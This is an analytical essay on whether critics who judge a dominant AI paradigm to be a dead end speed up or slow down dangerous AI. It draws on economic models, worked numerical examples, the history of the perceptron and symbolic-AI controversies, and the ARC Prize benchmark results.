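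With these numbers, the two firms together do an average of 14.9 years of risky research per successful drug. If they shared everything, they would need 11 years, 26% less, and the cost would fall from $499 million to $382 million. The incentive to hide hardly depends on the size of the smaller prize. A firm loses nothing by revealing its dead ends if that prize is worth nothing, but if it is worth even one dollar after costs, both firms keep their dead ends secret, and the loss is $19.3 million, or 12% of what they could have earned together.

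Paying firms to disclose dead ends could be very cheap. In the one-dollar case, a neutral go-between could get both firms to report dead ends immediately if the stronger firm agreed to pay the weaker 50 cents for its information and the weaker agreed to pay the stronger 20 cents. The go-between is necessary because a buyer who has already heard the information no longer needs to pay for it. Akcigit and Liu don't propose this as a practical scheme, and it works only if a firm can prove that its dead end is real.

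A safety-minded critic who stays silent resembles the firm that keeps quiet about a dead end, although her motive is different. This is the best support that any of these models gives to the argument for silence, because telling researchers about a dead end saves them years. But this assumes that they can check the claim and already know where to go next. A critic of LLMs has an argument that other experts dispute, and she may have no alternative to offer. Also, a firm in the model that learns of a dead end turns to the smaller, certain prize. An AI company would be making the same move if it gave up on AGI and concentrated on customer-service software, which would bring dangerous AI no closer.

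Firms can also infer a good deal about a failure that nobody discloses. The weaker firm loses two-thirds of its confidence without being told anything. If its rival patents the smaller prize during the first 36 months, it knows immediately that the risky line has failed, because the rival would have had no other reason to switch so soon. AI researchers can likewise notice that a competitor has stopped announcing progress or that its best people have left to try something else. A critic who speaks up adds less when researchers can already work out more from such signs.

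### Moving 45 people

An example with invented numbers shows how much these differences matter. Suppose 900 researchers work on paradigm A and 100 on paradigm B. Only one of the two can produce dangerous AI, and whichever it is would take ten years to do so with its current staff. The speed of progress is proportional to the square root of the number of researchers, so quadrupling the number of researchers doubles the speed. A critic then says publicly that A is a dead end, and 45 of its researchers (5%) leave.

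If she is right and all 45 join B, its staff grows from 100 to 145, and the wait falls to 10 × √(100/145) = 8.3 years. But she may not have told them which alternative to join. If they spread evenly over ten alternatives, including B, then B gains 4.5 people on average and the wait falls only to 9.8 years. If she is wrong, A is the approach that works, and losing 45 of its 900 researchers raises the wait to 10 × √(900/855) = 10.3 years.

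| Where the 45 people go | Wait if B works | Wait if A works | Break-even chance that she is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to B | 8.3 years | 10.3 years | 13% |
| Evenly over ten alternatives, including B | 9.8 years | 10.3 years | 54% |

Let *q* be the chance that the critic is right. When everyone goes to B, the correction brings dangerous AI forward by 1.70 years with probability *q* and delays it by 0.26 years with probability 1 − *q*. The break-even chance is the value of *q* at which the expected speed-up equals the expected delay. This happens when 1.70*q* = 0.26(1 − *q*), which gives *q* = 0.26 ÷ 1.96, or about 13%. When people spread out, the speed-up is only 0.22 years, and the break-even chance is 0.26 ÷ 0.48, or about 54%.

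A critic who is 70% sure of her verdict is above both thresholds. She can expect to bring dangerous AI forward by about 13 months if everyone she convinces joins B, but by only about four weeks if they scatter. A critic who is 30% sure can expect to bring it forward by about four months in the first case and to delay it by about six weeks in the second. The effect therefore depends heavily on whether a critic names the alternative or gives reasons that reveal it.

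The first threshold is low because B has so few people. One researcher is nine times as large a share of a group of 100 as of a group of 900. For a critic who is 50% sure, a small correction therefore speeds up progress on average if more than one in nine of the people who leave A end up on B. The thresholds depend little on the square root. If progress were proportional to the number of researchers, they would hardly change, at about 15% and 55%, although the gains and losses would be about twice as large.

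The example leaves out several things that would usually reduce the critic's influence. It assumes that the 45 people start work on B at once, without retraining, and are as useful there as those who chose it years ago. It counts only researchers, although computing power and money may matter more. Perhaps most importantly, it assumes that nobody would ever have discovered A's failings without the critic.

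Suppose instead that A is a dead end and that the whole field would realise this after five years and move to B. The critic's 45 early converts would then bring dangerous AI forward from 6.6 years to 6.3, a speed-up of about four months, compared with 1.7 years if the field never found out.

Other omissions could work in the opposite direction. If B needs a critical mass of researchers, 45 newcomers might take it from no progress to rapid progress. Some of those who leave A might be exceptionally able, since the first people to see what is wrong with a popular approach may also be good at finding a better one. The correction might also attract people from outside the field. In the example, every year of delay has the same value whether dangerous AI comes from A or from B, but this may not hold if one of them is easier to make safe.

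### Tasks A to Z again

The commenter who answered Ruthenis with an example economy of 26 tasks, A to Z, was describing a market-size effect. If every task is worth the same and cheap LLMs do A to Q, a new paradigm is left with only R to Z, about a third of its potential market, so investors have much less reason to back it. The commenter thought safety researchers could also gain time for more fundamental work during the years LLMs would take to spread through the easy tasks.

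The argument treats the newcomer mainly as a substitute for LLMs. But if a job requires both easy and hard tasks, the two kinds of AI are complements, meaning that each is worth more when the other is cheap. Suppose software can do everything needed to build a house except lay the bricks. The cheaper the rest becomes, the more a builder will pay for a bricklaying machine, because bricklaying now delays every house. Acemoglu and colleagues found that when two technologies are complements, research flows to the one that is behind until it catches up. Cheap LLMs would then increase the reward for automating R to Z, and promoting LLMs to draw research away from their rivals would backfire.

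Most jobs probably combine easy and hard tasks, so LLMs may compete with the next paradigm in some markets and create demand for it in others. Which effect is stronger depends on the economy, and being confident that LLMs are a dead end does not help a critic determine it.

The models in this section all assume a fixed number of researchers, so they cannot capture the commenter's worry that hype about LLMs would draw scientists into AI from other fields. Kitcher, who made this assumption, called it "surely unreasonable".

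The effect could easily be larger than that of a correction. Suppose excitement about LLMs doubles the field from 1,000 researchers to 2,000, and one in ten still works on B, so B's staff rises from 100 to 200. If B is the paradigm that works, the wait falls from ten years to 7.1. That is a bigger speed-up than the critic caused when all 45 of her converts moved to B. Hype on this scale would delay B only if it cut B's share of researchers by more than half.

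## What happened when critics attacked neural networks and symbolic AI

In those models, the effect of a correction depends on what researchers are competing for and what they already believe. AI's history offers some evidence about both. In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert attacked neural networks in a book that many people still blame for stopping work on them for a decade. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the mathematician James Lighthill attacked symbolic AI, and in 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky criticised both approaches. Some of these critics were right and some had influence, but none is known to have led many researchers to adopt a better paradigm.

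### What a perceptron cannot compute

In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, a machine that learned to sort simple images. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes the first large one, the Mark 1. Its 20-by-20 grid of light sensors fed 512 association units, each connected to at most 40 sensors, and these fed eight output units. An output unit multiplied each incoming signal by a weight, added up the results and fired if the total exceeded a threshold. Training changed only these weights, so in modern terms the perceptron had a single layer. Rosenblatt showed that if any setting of the weights would do a task, training would find one in a finite number of steps.

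For some tasks, however, no setting works. For example, suppose a hall light with a switch at each end of the hall is on when exactly one switch is up, and a unit has to tell from the switches whether the light is on. Each switch counts as 1 when up and 0 when down, the unit's weights are *a* and *b*, and its threshold is *t*.

- With both switches down, the total is 0 and the unit must stay silent, so *t* is at least 0.
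- With only the first switch up, the unit must fire, so *a* is greater than *t*.
- With only the second switch up, it must fire again, so *b* is greater than *t*.
- With both switches up, it must stay silent, so *a* + *b* is no greater than *t*.

The second and third conditions make *a* + *b* greater than 2*t*. Since *t* is not negative, *a* + *b* is also greater than *t*, which contradicts the fourth condition. Logicians call this function "exclusive or" (XOR).

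Adding one unit between the switches and the output solves the problem. This unit fires only when both switches are up, and then sends −2 to the output unit. If the output unit gives each switch a weight of 1 and fires when its total exceeds 0.5, it fires when one switch is up, because the total is 1, but not when both are up, because the total is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0.

Minsky and Papert, who worked at MIT, began their study in 1963 and published it as *Perceptrons* in 1969. They extended the light-switch problem to parity, which means deciding whether the number of lit points in an image is odd or even. They proved that a perceptron can do this only if at least one association unit sees every point. Their method was to turn questions about computation into questions about polynomials. In *Marvin Minsky*, Aaronson counts this method among his influences. Suppose no association unit sees more than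 *k* of the image's *n* points. Then the output unit's average total over all images with *m* lit points is a polynomial in *m* of degree at most *k*. If the perceptron gets parity right, this average is above the threshold for odd *m* and below it for even *m*, so it crosses the threshold *n* times as *m* goes from 0 to *n*. A polynomial of degree *k* can cross at most *k* times, so *k* must be as large as *n*. On the Mark 1, *k* was at most 40 and *n* was 400.

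Minsky and Papert proved a similar result for connectedness, the task of deciding whether the lit points form a single shape. On a 100-by-100 image, some association units would each need input from hundreds of points. They added that an ordinary computer program could do both tasks easily. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied in 1970 that people can't tell at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots either, and that Rosenblatt was trying to imitate human perception.

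The theorems are correct, but they apply to networks with one layer of adjustable weights. Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" about networks with more layers, and they called confirming or rejecting that judgement an important research problem. Specialists already knew that an extra layer could compute XOR, because a 1961 review had used it as an example, but they lacked a reliable way to train that layer.

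Many readers missed the distinction. *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, a chapter of an online course, compares the theorems with the conclusions people drew from them. For instance, nobody in 1969 knew an efficient way to train a multilayer network, and readers took this to mean that none existed. Papert complained in 1988 that the field had appropriated the book as proof that neural networks were "universally bad", but he and Minsky were partly responsible. In a 1971 report to their laboratory's funding agencies, they wrote that almost nothing was known about one kind of multilayer network, but that they believed it could do little more than a simple perceptron.

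### A decline that began before the book

According to the standard story, the book killed research on neural networks. Papert mocked this story in *One AI or Many?*, reprinted by the Daily Papert, by telling it as a fairy tale about two sister sciences, one natural and one artificial. Minsky had been more willing to take credit, telling an interviewer in 1981 that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons before 1969 and that "our book put a stop to those".

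By 1969, however, two of the three main American groups had already left neural network research. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University spent years trying to train more than one layer and gave up in about 1965. Widrow applied the group's training rule to radio antennas that tuned out interference, and engineers elsewhere used it in modems. At the Stanford Research Institute, a separate organisation, Charles Rosen's group ran out of money for neural networks in 1966. The group hired a former student of Minsky's to teach them LISP, the main programming language of symbolic AI, and built a robot called Shakey that planned its actions by reasoning with symbols.

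Rosenblatt continued his work and wanted to build a perceptron, called Tobermory, that could see, hear and speak. But the Office of Naval Research, his main supporter, made grants of around $40,000 to $50,000, and the much richer Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) preferred symbolic AI. Marvin Denicoff of the naval office told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money "well before" the book appeared, because he offered no large practical benefit. A colleague at Cornell University blamed the Mansfield Amendment, a rule in the 1970 US defence budget that limited military funding to research with direct military relevance. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

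These dates rule out the book as the main cause of the decline, but its authors may still have contributed in other ways. Minsky had argued against perceptrons at conferences since the late 1950s and in print since 1961. Rosen remembered that Minsky "knocked the hell out of our perceptron business", and Minsky also advised Rosen's institute a couple of times. The researchers whom Olazaran interviewed agreed that such arguments had hurt the field by the mid-1960s. But Widrow and Nils Nilsson, a leading member of Rosen's group, said they left simply because they had got as far as they could. They did not need Minsky to see this, since Rosenblatt himself had published a list of fifteen unsolved problems in 1962, including how to train the earlier layers.

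In a later article, *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, Olazaran (1996) concluded that people came to believe Minsky and Papert had refuted the whole approach because of the rise of symbolic AI, whose supporters by then controlled money and positions. If so, the book mattered mostly after people had left neural networks, because it gave funders and students a reason not to go back. The US defence research agency remembered it that way in a 1988 study, writing that it had largely abandoned neural networks after Minsky and Papert pointed out the XOR problem.

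The people who left neural networks moved to engineering and to symbolic AI, which was thriving and had money, a programming language and people who could teach it. Neural networks turned out to be the paradigm behind today's most capable systems, so to the extent that Minsky and Papert caused the move to symbolic AI, they slowed AI down.

### What brought neural networks back

A small number of researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Teuvo Kohonen, Stephen Grossberg and Kunihiko Fukushima, kept working on neural networks through the 1970s. Many of them were in Europe and Japan and closer to neuroscience and psychology than to AI. They acted like the stubborn scientists in Zollman's simulations. In *Reflections on connectionist modeling* (2023), a former graduate student recalls a course before 1986 in which the professor assigned practically every article ever written about networks of artificial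 neurons.

The missing training method was backpropagation, which showed that the conjecture that extra layers would be sterile was wrong. It requires units whose output changes smoothly, because with a unit that is either on or off, there is no way to tell whether a slightly different weight would have helped. After an error, the procedure works backwards from the output, using calculus to find how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and then adjusts all the weights slightly. Paul Werbos described the idea in 1974, and several others, including Yann LeCun, found versions of it independently. It became famous in 1986, when David Rumelhart, James McClelland and their colleagues published *Parallel Distributed Processing*, a two-volume work on neural networks.

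In the epilogue to the 1988 edition of *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert argued that little of significance had changed since 1969. They predicted that networks trained by gradual adjustment would do well on small problems and fail on large ones, because training would be too slow or would get stuck on poor solutions. They thought a mind had to be a collection of many different specialised methods. In *Logical Versus Analogical or Symbolic Versus Connectionist or Neat Versus Scruffy*, Minsky (1991) rejected both the view that neural networks would soon overtake symbolic systems and the view that manipulating symbols was the only viable approach. The 1988 prediction about size has proved less accurate than their 1969 verdict on the paradigm, since developers now train networks with hundreds of billions of weights by a later version of the same procedure.

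This time the critics had little effect on the number of people joining. Olazaran cites a survey of publications that found the neural-network community grew from about 200 researchers to 1,200 between 1986 and 1988. A first international conference drew 1,500 people in 1987, and the next year's drew 2,200. Few of the newcomers can have been disillusioned symbolic AI researchers. In a 1990 survey of 700 people in the field, 34% had come from electrical engineering, 19% from the physical sciences, 18% from computer science, and only 5% from psychology and cognitive science. Kitcher's model assumes a fixed pool of scientists, so it would not have accounted for most of this growth.

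Neural networks still took a long time to win. In *Neurons spike back*, Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018) gathered 106,278 publications on neural networks, using search terms such as "deep learning" and "perceptron", and 65,522 on symbolic AI, using terms such as "expert system" and "logic programming". They then compared how many publications from each collection researchers cited over time. They date the spectacular results of neural networks from 2010 onwards and credit huge data sets and much greater computing power. Their labels are rough, because "tree search" counts as symbolic even though some of the best-known game-playing neural networks rely on it. Citation counts also measure influence, so they can rise without any researchers switching approaches.

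In 2012, Hinton and two students entered an image-recognition contest with neural networks trained on more than a million photographs. The networks' five best guesses missed the right label for 15% of the test images, compared with 26% for the next-best team. Hinton had argued for neural networks for decades without persuading most computer-vision researchers, but this result, which anyone could check, persuaded them to switch within a few years.

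Hardware also limits how much delay anyone can blame on Minsky and Papert. A commenter on *The Perceptron Controversy*, a forum post, argued that neural networks could not have succeeded twenty years earlier because they would have needed an unaffordable amount of silicon. If backpropagation had caught on in 1970, researchers would still have had to wait for the chips and the data. With a method ready, they might have used the chips sooner, but the speed-up would probably have been much smaller than the sixteen years between 1970 and 1986.

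### Dreyfus and the rules that people do not follow

At the 1988 conference, Minsky defended himself before an audience of neural-network researchers. According to a report that Olazaran quotes, he joked, "I was wrong about Dreyfus too, but I haven't admitted it yet." By then, Dreyfus had been the best-known opponent of symbolic AI for more than twenty years. In 1965 he wrote "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence" for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and he developed its argument in his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*.

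Dreyfus denied that intelligent behaviour consists of applying rules to facts. A rule such as "stop at a red light" has exceptions, for example when a police officer waves the traffic on. A programmer can write more rules to cover the exceptions, but then needs still more rules for when those apply. Dreyfus argued that people escape this regress because their bodies, needs and upbringing mean they already understand the situation they are in. Someone crossing a kitchen notices a pan boiling over without checking whether each object in the room matters. He also compared AI researchers to alchemists, whose early successes encouraged them to pursue a goal that their methods could never reach.

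Most of the field responded to Dreyfus with hostility. Papert wrote a long rebuttal in 1968, subtitled "A Budget of Fallacies". Dreyfus had emphasized how badly computers played chess, and in 1967 an MIT program called Mac Hack beat him at it, which his opponents enjoyed. The game had little bearing on his main argument. He was right that the field was promising too much. In the late 1950s, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took about forty. He was also right that hand-written rules would not produce common sense, at least at any scale anyone has tried.

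Dreyfus's clearest influence was on Terry Winograd, whose program SHRDLU had been one of symbolic AI's great successes. It could discuss a simulated table of coloured blocks and move them on request. After long discussions with Dreyfus and others, Winograd lost faith in the approach. In 1986 he published a book with Fernando Flores that drew on the same philosophers as Dreyfus, and he began to study how to design computers for people to use. The criticism had moved one of the field's best researchers to a subject that brought human-level AI no closer.

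Dreyfus's 1972 book criticized symbolic AI in detail but offered no rival method that a laboratory could adopt. He and his brother Stuart later wrote sympathetically about neural networks in a 1988 issue of the journal *Daedalus* titled *Artificial Intelligence*, although they doubted that networks would easily acquire common sense. They were commenting on a revival that others had started two years earlier.

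### Lighthill and the money

Lighthill was advising the people who paid AI researchers, so he did not have to persuade the researchers themselves. Britain's Science Research Council asked him to assess the field and published his report in 1973, with replies from several researchers.

Lighthill's main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion. A program that solves problems by trying possible sequences of actions may do well in a small test and fail in the real world, because the number of sequences grows too fast as they get longer. With ten possible actions at each step, there are 100,000 sequences of five actions but 100 billion billion of twenty. A computer that runs a thousand times faster can look only three steps further ahead. Programs need knowledge to avoid trying most of these sequences, and Lighthill thought that researchers had underestimated how much knowledge they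 would have to supply.

Lighthill divided AI into advanced automation, computer models of the brain and nervous system, and robotics, which was supposed to connect the two. He thought automation could succeed if it stayed close to engineering, and brain models if they stayed close to psychology and neurobiology, but he saw no separate future for robotics. John McCarthy, the inventor of LISP, replied that Lighthill had overlooked AI's real subject. McCarthy thought researchers could study problem solving for its own sake, whether by people, animals or machines.

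Lighthill's diagnosis was fair for the programs of his time, and it had consequences. Olazaran reports cuts in British AI, mainly in robotics. The main British centre for robotics was Edinburgh University, which had built a robot called Freddy. Olazaran also reports later cuts in American robotics, but these are harder to attribute to Lighthill because ARPA was already demanding research with military uses.

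Neural networks had more to gain from Lighthill than from any other critic of symbolic AI. His report gave brain models as much attention as symbolic AI, and Britain had people who could have used the money symbolic AI lost, including Hinton, David Willshaw and Igor Aleksander. But Olazaran does not trace their work to the report, and there is no known case of a symbolic AI researcher who moved to neural networks because of it. Lighthill's correction kept money away from symbolic AI for about a decade. The British government started spending heavily on AI again in the 1980s, in response to a ten-year, $850 million Japanese computer project, and much of the new money went to expert systems, symbolic programs that apply hand-written rules in the way Lighthill had doubted.

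### Yudkowsky against both camps

Unlike these critics, Yudkowsky was trying to prevent a catastrophe, so his case is the closest precedent for the dilemma Byrnes describes. He had been commenting on the rivalry since at least 1998, when he defined the two sides for an internet mailing list in *Classical AI vs. connectionism* (Yudkowsky, 1998). Four years later he published his own theory in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002), which described intelligence as a system of specialised parts on five levels: code, the senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation.

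Yudkowsky's best-known criticism is the essay "Logical or Connectionist AI?", published on 17 November 2008 during his long online debate with Hanson about how suddenly AI might overtake people. He argued that supporters of neural networks had marketed them as a rebellion against logic, as if these were the only two choices, so that every failure of symbolic AI counted as evidence for neural networks. Yudkowsky replied that a thousand failed designs do not show which design will work, just as a computer that stops when unplugged does not show that good computers run without electricity. "Failure by Analogy", published the next day, criticised people who expected a network to be intelligent because it resembled a brain.

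Yudkowsky was confident that symbolic AI would not produce general intelligence even on a computer the size of the moon. He was more careful about neural networks, noting that they too had failed to produce "real AI" for thirty years but that this alone supported no particular conclusion. When a forum member asked in 2023 why Yudkowsky had changed his mind, another replied that he had never denied that neural networks could work. According to this reply, his main objection was that nobody could understand them well enough to make them safe, and his mistake was about timing, which nearly everyone else had also got wrong. This reading is generous, since the essay mocked neural networks as a stale idea, but it fits the essay's wording. In a 2023 talk, Yudkowsky guessed that AI smarter than humanity might be no more than two major breakthroughs away, on a path he had not favoured in 2008.

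No AI researcher is known to have changed paradigm because of these essays. In the comments, readers argued about whether it had taken seventeen years to get from the perceptron to backpropagation, and one accused Yudkowsky of repeating myths about Minsky and Papert's book. Nobody commented when a forum member, MinibearRex (2012), reposted the essay for discussion in October 2012, the month Hinton's team won the image contest.

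Yudkowsky does seem to have influenced AI in another way. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky got many people interested in AGI and helped the AI company DeepMind get funding. If Altman is right, Yudkowsky sped up capability research by convincing people that AGI was possible and important, while his opinion of researchers' methods made little difference. DeepMind built its early successes on neural networks.

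### What the cases imply for premises 1 and 2

The first premise of the argument for silence requires the critic to know that a paradigm will not produce dangerous AI. Minsky and Papert understood perceptrons as well as anyone, having spent six years studying them, and they proved their results. But their proofs covered only one kind of network, and they guessed wrong about the rest of the paradigm. Critics of LLMs have no comparable theorem even about today's models, so they have weaker grounds for a verdict than Minsky and Papert had.

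The criticisms of symbolic AI have held up better than those of neural networks, but they remain unproven because nobody has spent hundreds of billions of dollars on hand-written rules. Neural networks also looked like a dead end until they had enough data and computing power. A critic in 1975 who judged both paradigms by their results would have had good reason to reject both, but would have been wrong about neural networks.

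The record is mixed on the second premise, that a correction would move a meaningful share of effort. Lighthill moved money because a single council controlled much of it. Minsky's criticism helped empty a field whose members were already stuck and had somewhere else to go. Dreyfus had no such advantages and moved few people, while Yudkowsky's essays had no visible effect. A safety-minded critic might therefore worry less about publishing an essay than about privately advising a funder or laboratory head, especially if the laboratory's results have begun to disappoint.

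When researchers did move, they went to whatever was already working or already funded. Widrow's group went into signal processing, Rosen's into symbolic AI and Winograd into design, while some of the money affected by Lighthill's report left the field. Neural networks gained researchers when somebody showed how to train them, and gained far more when they began to win contests. The argument for silence requires researchers to move to an alternative that is still obscure, as Byrnes expects the successor to LLMs to be, and such an alternative would have attracted few of these people.

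Four cases cannot show how often this happens, and they are not a fair sample. Historians write about criticisms that became famous, which probably makes critics look more influential than they usually are. Much of the evidence about the 1960s comes from interviews in 1989, when the revival of neural networks had given everyone involved a reason to tell the story in their own favour. Olazaran also began from the view that evidence alone never settles a scientific dispute, so he was looking for social causes. The field was tiny by today's standards, with perhaps a hundred groups experimenting with perceptrons. One American agency provided about three-quarters of the country's AI funding between 1964 and 1974. Several rich companies now make funding decisions separately, so no single adviser could do what Lighthill did. Some of the most effective corrections may also be missing from the record,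 since a researcher who drops a project after talking to a colleague seldom publishes the reason.

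## The dispute over whether large language models are a dead end

Critics of LLMs are easier to judge than Dreyfus or Lighthill were, because companies were spending enormous sums on the paradigm while the critics attacked it. Some of these critics are among the most honoured people in AI. Anyone deciding whether to join them can look at how their predictions have fared and what researchers did after hearing them.

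### What the critics predicted

On Christmas Day 2022, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made seven predictions about GPT-4. He expected it to make foolish errors, invent facts, reason unreliably about the physical, psychological and mathematical world, and behave unpredictably when connected to other software. He also wrote that LLMs would be at most part of the eventual solution, alongside built-in knowledge and explicit tools for reasoning. In *ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be*, Marcus (2025) judged that almost all of the list still held for every later model. GPT-4 did have most of these faults. But by the end of 2026 LLMs were helping to prove famous theorems, so his prediction about mathematics no longer holds.

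LeCun made a more specific claim in a 2022 podcast, saying that no LLM, however large, would learn from text that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. About a year later, chatbots were answering such questions correctly. In 2024 he called LLMs "an off-ramp, a distraction, a dead end" on the path to human-level intelligence, according to Freethink's *LLMs are a dead end to AGI, says François Chollet*.

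He also made a mathematical argument on his lecture slides in 2023. An LLM writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose each token has a chance *e* of making the answer irrecoverably wrong. The chance that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is then (1 − *e*)^*n*. If *e* is 0.1%, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of being correct, and one of 10,000 tokens has a chance of about 1 in 22,000.

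The algebra is right, but the assumption that errors are permanent doesn't hold for later models. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 model took a test of visual puzzles. It wrote about 56,000 tokens per attempt, according to figures in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). LeCun's formula, with the same *e*, gives each attempt less than one chance in a trillion trillion of being correct. With six attempts at each puzzle, o3 scored 76%. Models of this kind often correct their own reasoning. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) quotes one that rejects its own solution partway through and starts looking for another arrangement of the boxes in the puzzle.

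Richard Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning, which trains a system by letting it act and rewarding good results. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that LLMs learn to imitate what people write, so they have no goal in the world and never discover whether an action had the effect they expected. He thinks systems that learn from their own experience will overtake LLMs. His claim is harder to check than LeCun's because developers now also use reinforcement learning in post-training. Sutton would be wrong if imitation followed by reinforcement learning turned out to be enough, but it is difficult to name a task that would settle this.

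None of these three critics is safety-minded, and neither is the fourth, François Chollet, who wants AGI sooner. LeCun does not worry about extinction, and Sutton has argued that AI will eventually succeed humanity and that people should not resist. Marcus comes closest. He signed the 2023 call for a pause and worries about misinformation and cybersecurity, but he describes himself as "at least modestly bullish on AGI".

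Ilya Sutskever fits the description better than any of them. He co-founded OpenAI, left in 2024 and started the company Safe Superintelligence. Marcus quotes him as saying in November 2025 that LLMs "generalize dramatically worse than people". In the same interview, Sutskever gave some of his reasons but declined to describe his ideas for closing the gap, much as Byrnes withholds his alternative. But Sutskever is also trying to build his.

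### The five to ten years that Chollet thinks OpenAI cost

Chollet estimated the delay in another interview with Patel, in June 2024. The blog post *Is AI about to enter a period of stagnation* (2024) reprints the passage, in which Chollet blames OpenAI for both the new secrecy and the hype about LLMs.

To support his point about hype, he said that about a thousand times fewer people worked on AI in 2015 or 2016, yet progress was faster because they explored more directions. He gave no measure of progress, and any difference may simply be because early discoveries in a field are easier to make.

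Chollet's example of secrecy resembles how firms behave in Akcigit and Liu's model. He said the big laboratories had tried his visual puzzles, got bad results and published nothing. Outsiders therefore could not learn from the failure. If he is right, a correction from someone who has seen such results could be more useful to other researchers than one from a critic who has only read published papers.

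Chollet's estimate matters to a safety-minded critic. If researchers' focus on the wrong paradigm has delayed dangerous AI by several years, persuading them to leave it could undo some of that delay. Chollet considers the delay a loss and wants to make up the time. But his estimate depends on LLMs being a dead end, and he soon had to qualify that belief.

### A contest meant to redirect research

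In the same month as that interview, Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched the ARC Prize. Its stated purpose, according to its website as quoted by Freethink, was "to redirect more AI research focus toward architectures that might lead toward" AGI, and to keep breakthroughs from becoming trade secrets.

The contest uses a test that Chollet published in 2019, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. For example, pink outlines in the left grid might be filled in with yellow in the right one. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and gets two attempts. Every puzzle follows a different rule, so memorising old ones should not help. The rules require only ideas that small children have, such as objects and counting. Two people who took the hidden test scored 97% and 98%, while GPT-4o, one of the best LLMs of early 2024, scored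 5%.

The first year's prizes came to more than $1 million, half of it for the first entrant to reach 85%. Nobody did, and the organisers offered $1 million again for a harder version, ARC-AGI-2. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), each entry had 12 hours to solve 240 puzzles on four modest graphics chips with no internet connection. Winners had to publish their code. These rules kept out commercial LLMs, which run in their owners' data centres, and gave small teams a reason to find methods that needed less computing power.

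With the prize, Chollet disclosed all three things a correction can disclose: his verdict, the reason for it, and alternatives. He explained that an LLM retrieves memorised patterns and cannot combine them into a new procedure for a new problem. His favourite alternative was program synthesis guided by deep learning, in which a system searches for a short program that turns each input grid into its output, and a neural network suggests where to look.

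The scores below come from the organisers, the contestants and, for December 2026, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). The systems were not all tested on the same hidden set of puzzles, so small differences in score mean little.

| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | Contest winner | 20% |
| | 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% |
| | 2024 | Contest winner | 53.5% |
| | December 2024 | OpenAI's o3 | 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times the computing power |
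| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2025 | Contest winner | 24% |
| | December 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| | December 2025 | Google's Gemini 3 Pro with added software | 54% |
| | December 2026 | Contest winner | 91.25% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Best LLM at launch | 0.51% |
| | July 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| | September 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 62.7%, or 99.9% when it kept its reasoning between moves |
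| | December 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |
| | December 2026 | Contest winner | 72.56% |

### Where the contestants went

ARC contestants mostly moved towards neural networks. The winning program in 2020 used no LLM. It tried combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples, and *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes this approach as dominant for the next three years. Deep learning did not do well until 2024, the first year of the ARC Prize.

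Test-time training made the difference. Contestants trained the network a little further on each new puzzle's examples before it answered, instead of leaving its weights fixed. This directly addressed Chollet's complaint that LLMs cannot adapt to something new, without abandoning the network. The 2025 winner, a team from the chip company Nvidia, built on the previous winner's entry and added a large amount of artificial training data. The runner-up used a language model that fills in blanks instead of writing from left to right.

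Some researchers did work in the direction Chollet wanted. In 2025, $55,000 of the $75,000 for the top three paper awards went to researchers whose networks had no pre-training. The first-prize network had seven million weights, thousands of times fewer than a typical LLM, and scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 8% on ARC-AGI-2. In 2026 Case and Danger entered a purely symbolic program, described in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. It scored 13% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at a cost of a few thousandths of a cent per puzzle. Combined with the previous year's winning neural network, it reached 32% on the contest's leaderboard. Case and Danger argue that making AI systems more symbolic would make them easier to inspect and more secure, though they do not want the field to return to purely symbolic AI.

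The best evidence that the prize changed what professionals work on is a short passage in *ARC Prize 2024* (2024). It reports that the organisers had heard from seven well-funded start-ups that had shifted priorities to work on the ARC-AGI puzzles, and that several large companies had begun internal efforts. The organisers had an interest in believing the prize had this effect, and they did not say how many people moved or what they had been doing before. A start-up may also work on the puzzles with an LLM, in which case its paradigm has not changed.

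Interest has grown since then. The contest drew 1,430 teams in 2024, 1,455 in 2025 and 8,466 across its two tracks in 2026. Researchers also submitted 708 papers in 2026, up from 90 the year before. The 2026 increase came after LLMs had begun to do well on the tests, so contestants were not entering to get away from LLMs.

### How the laboratories passed

Six months after the contest began, OpenAI announced o3's score. Chollet wrote that o3 "fixes the fundamental limitation of the LLM paradigm", meaning LLMs' inability to recombine what they have learned to solve new problems. His best guess was that o3 uses an LLM to guide a search among many possible chains of reasoning, with one model generating steps and another evaluating them.

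This was close to the alternative he had recommended, with two differences. The programs o3 searched through were instructions in ordinary language, so it could not run one to see whether it worked. It also needed examples of good reasoning from people. Each puzzle cost about $26 in the cheaper setting and $4,560 in the other, while a person would do one for about $5.

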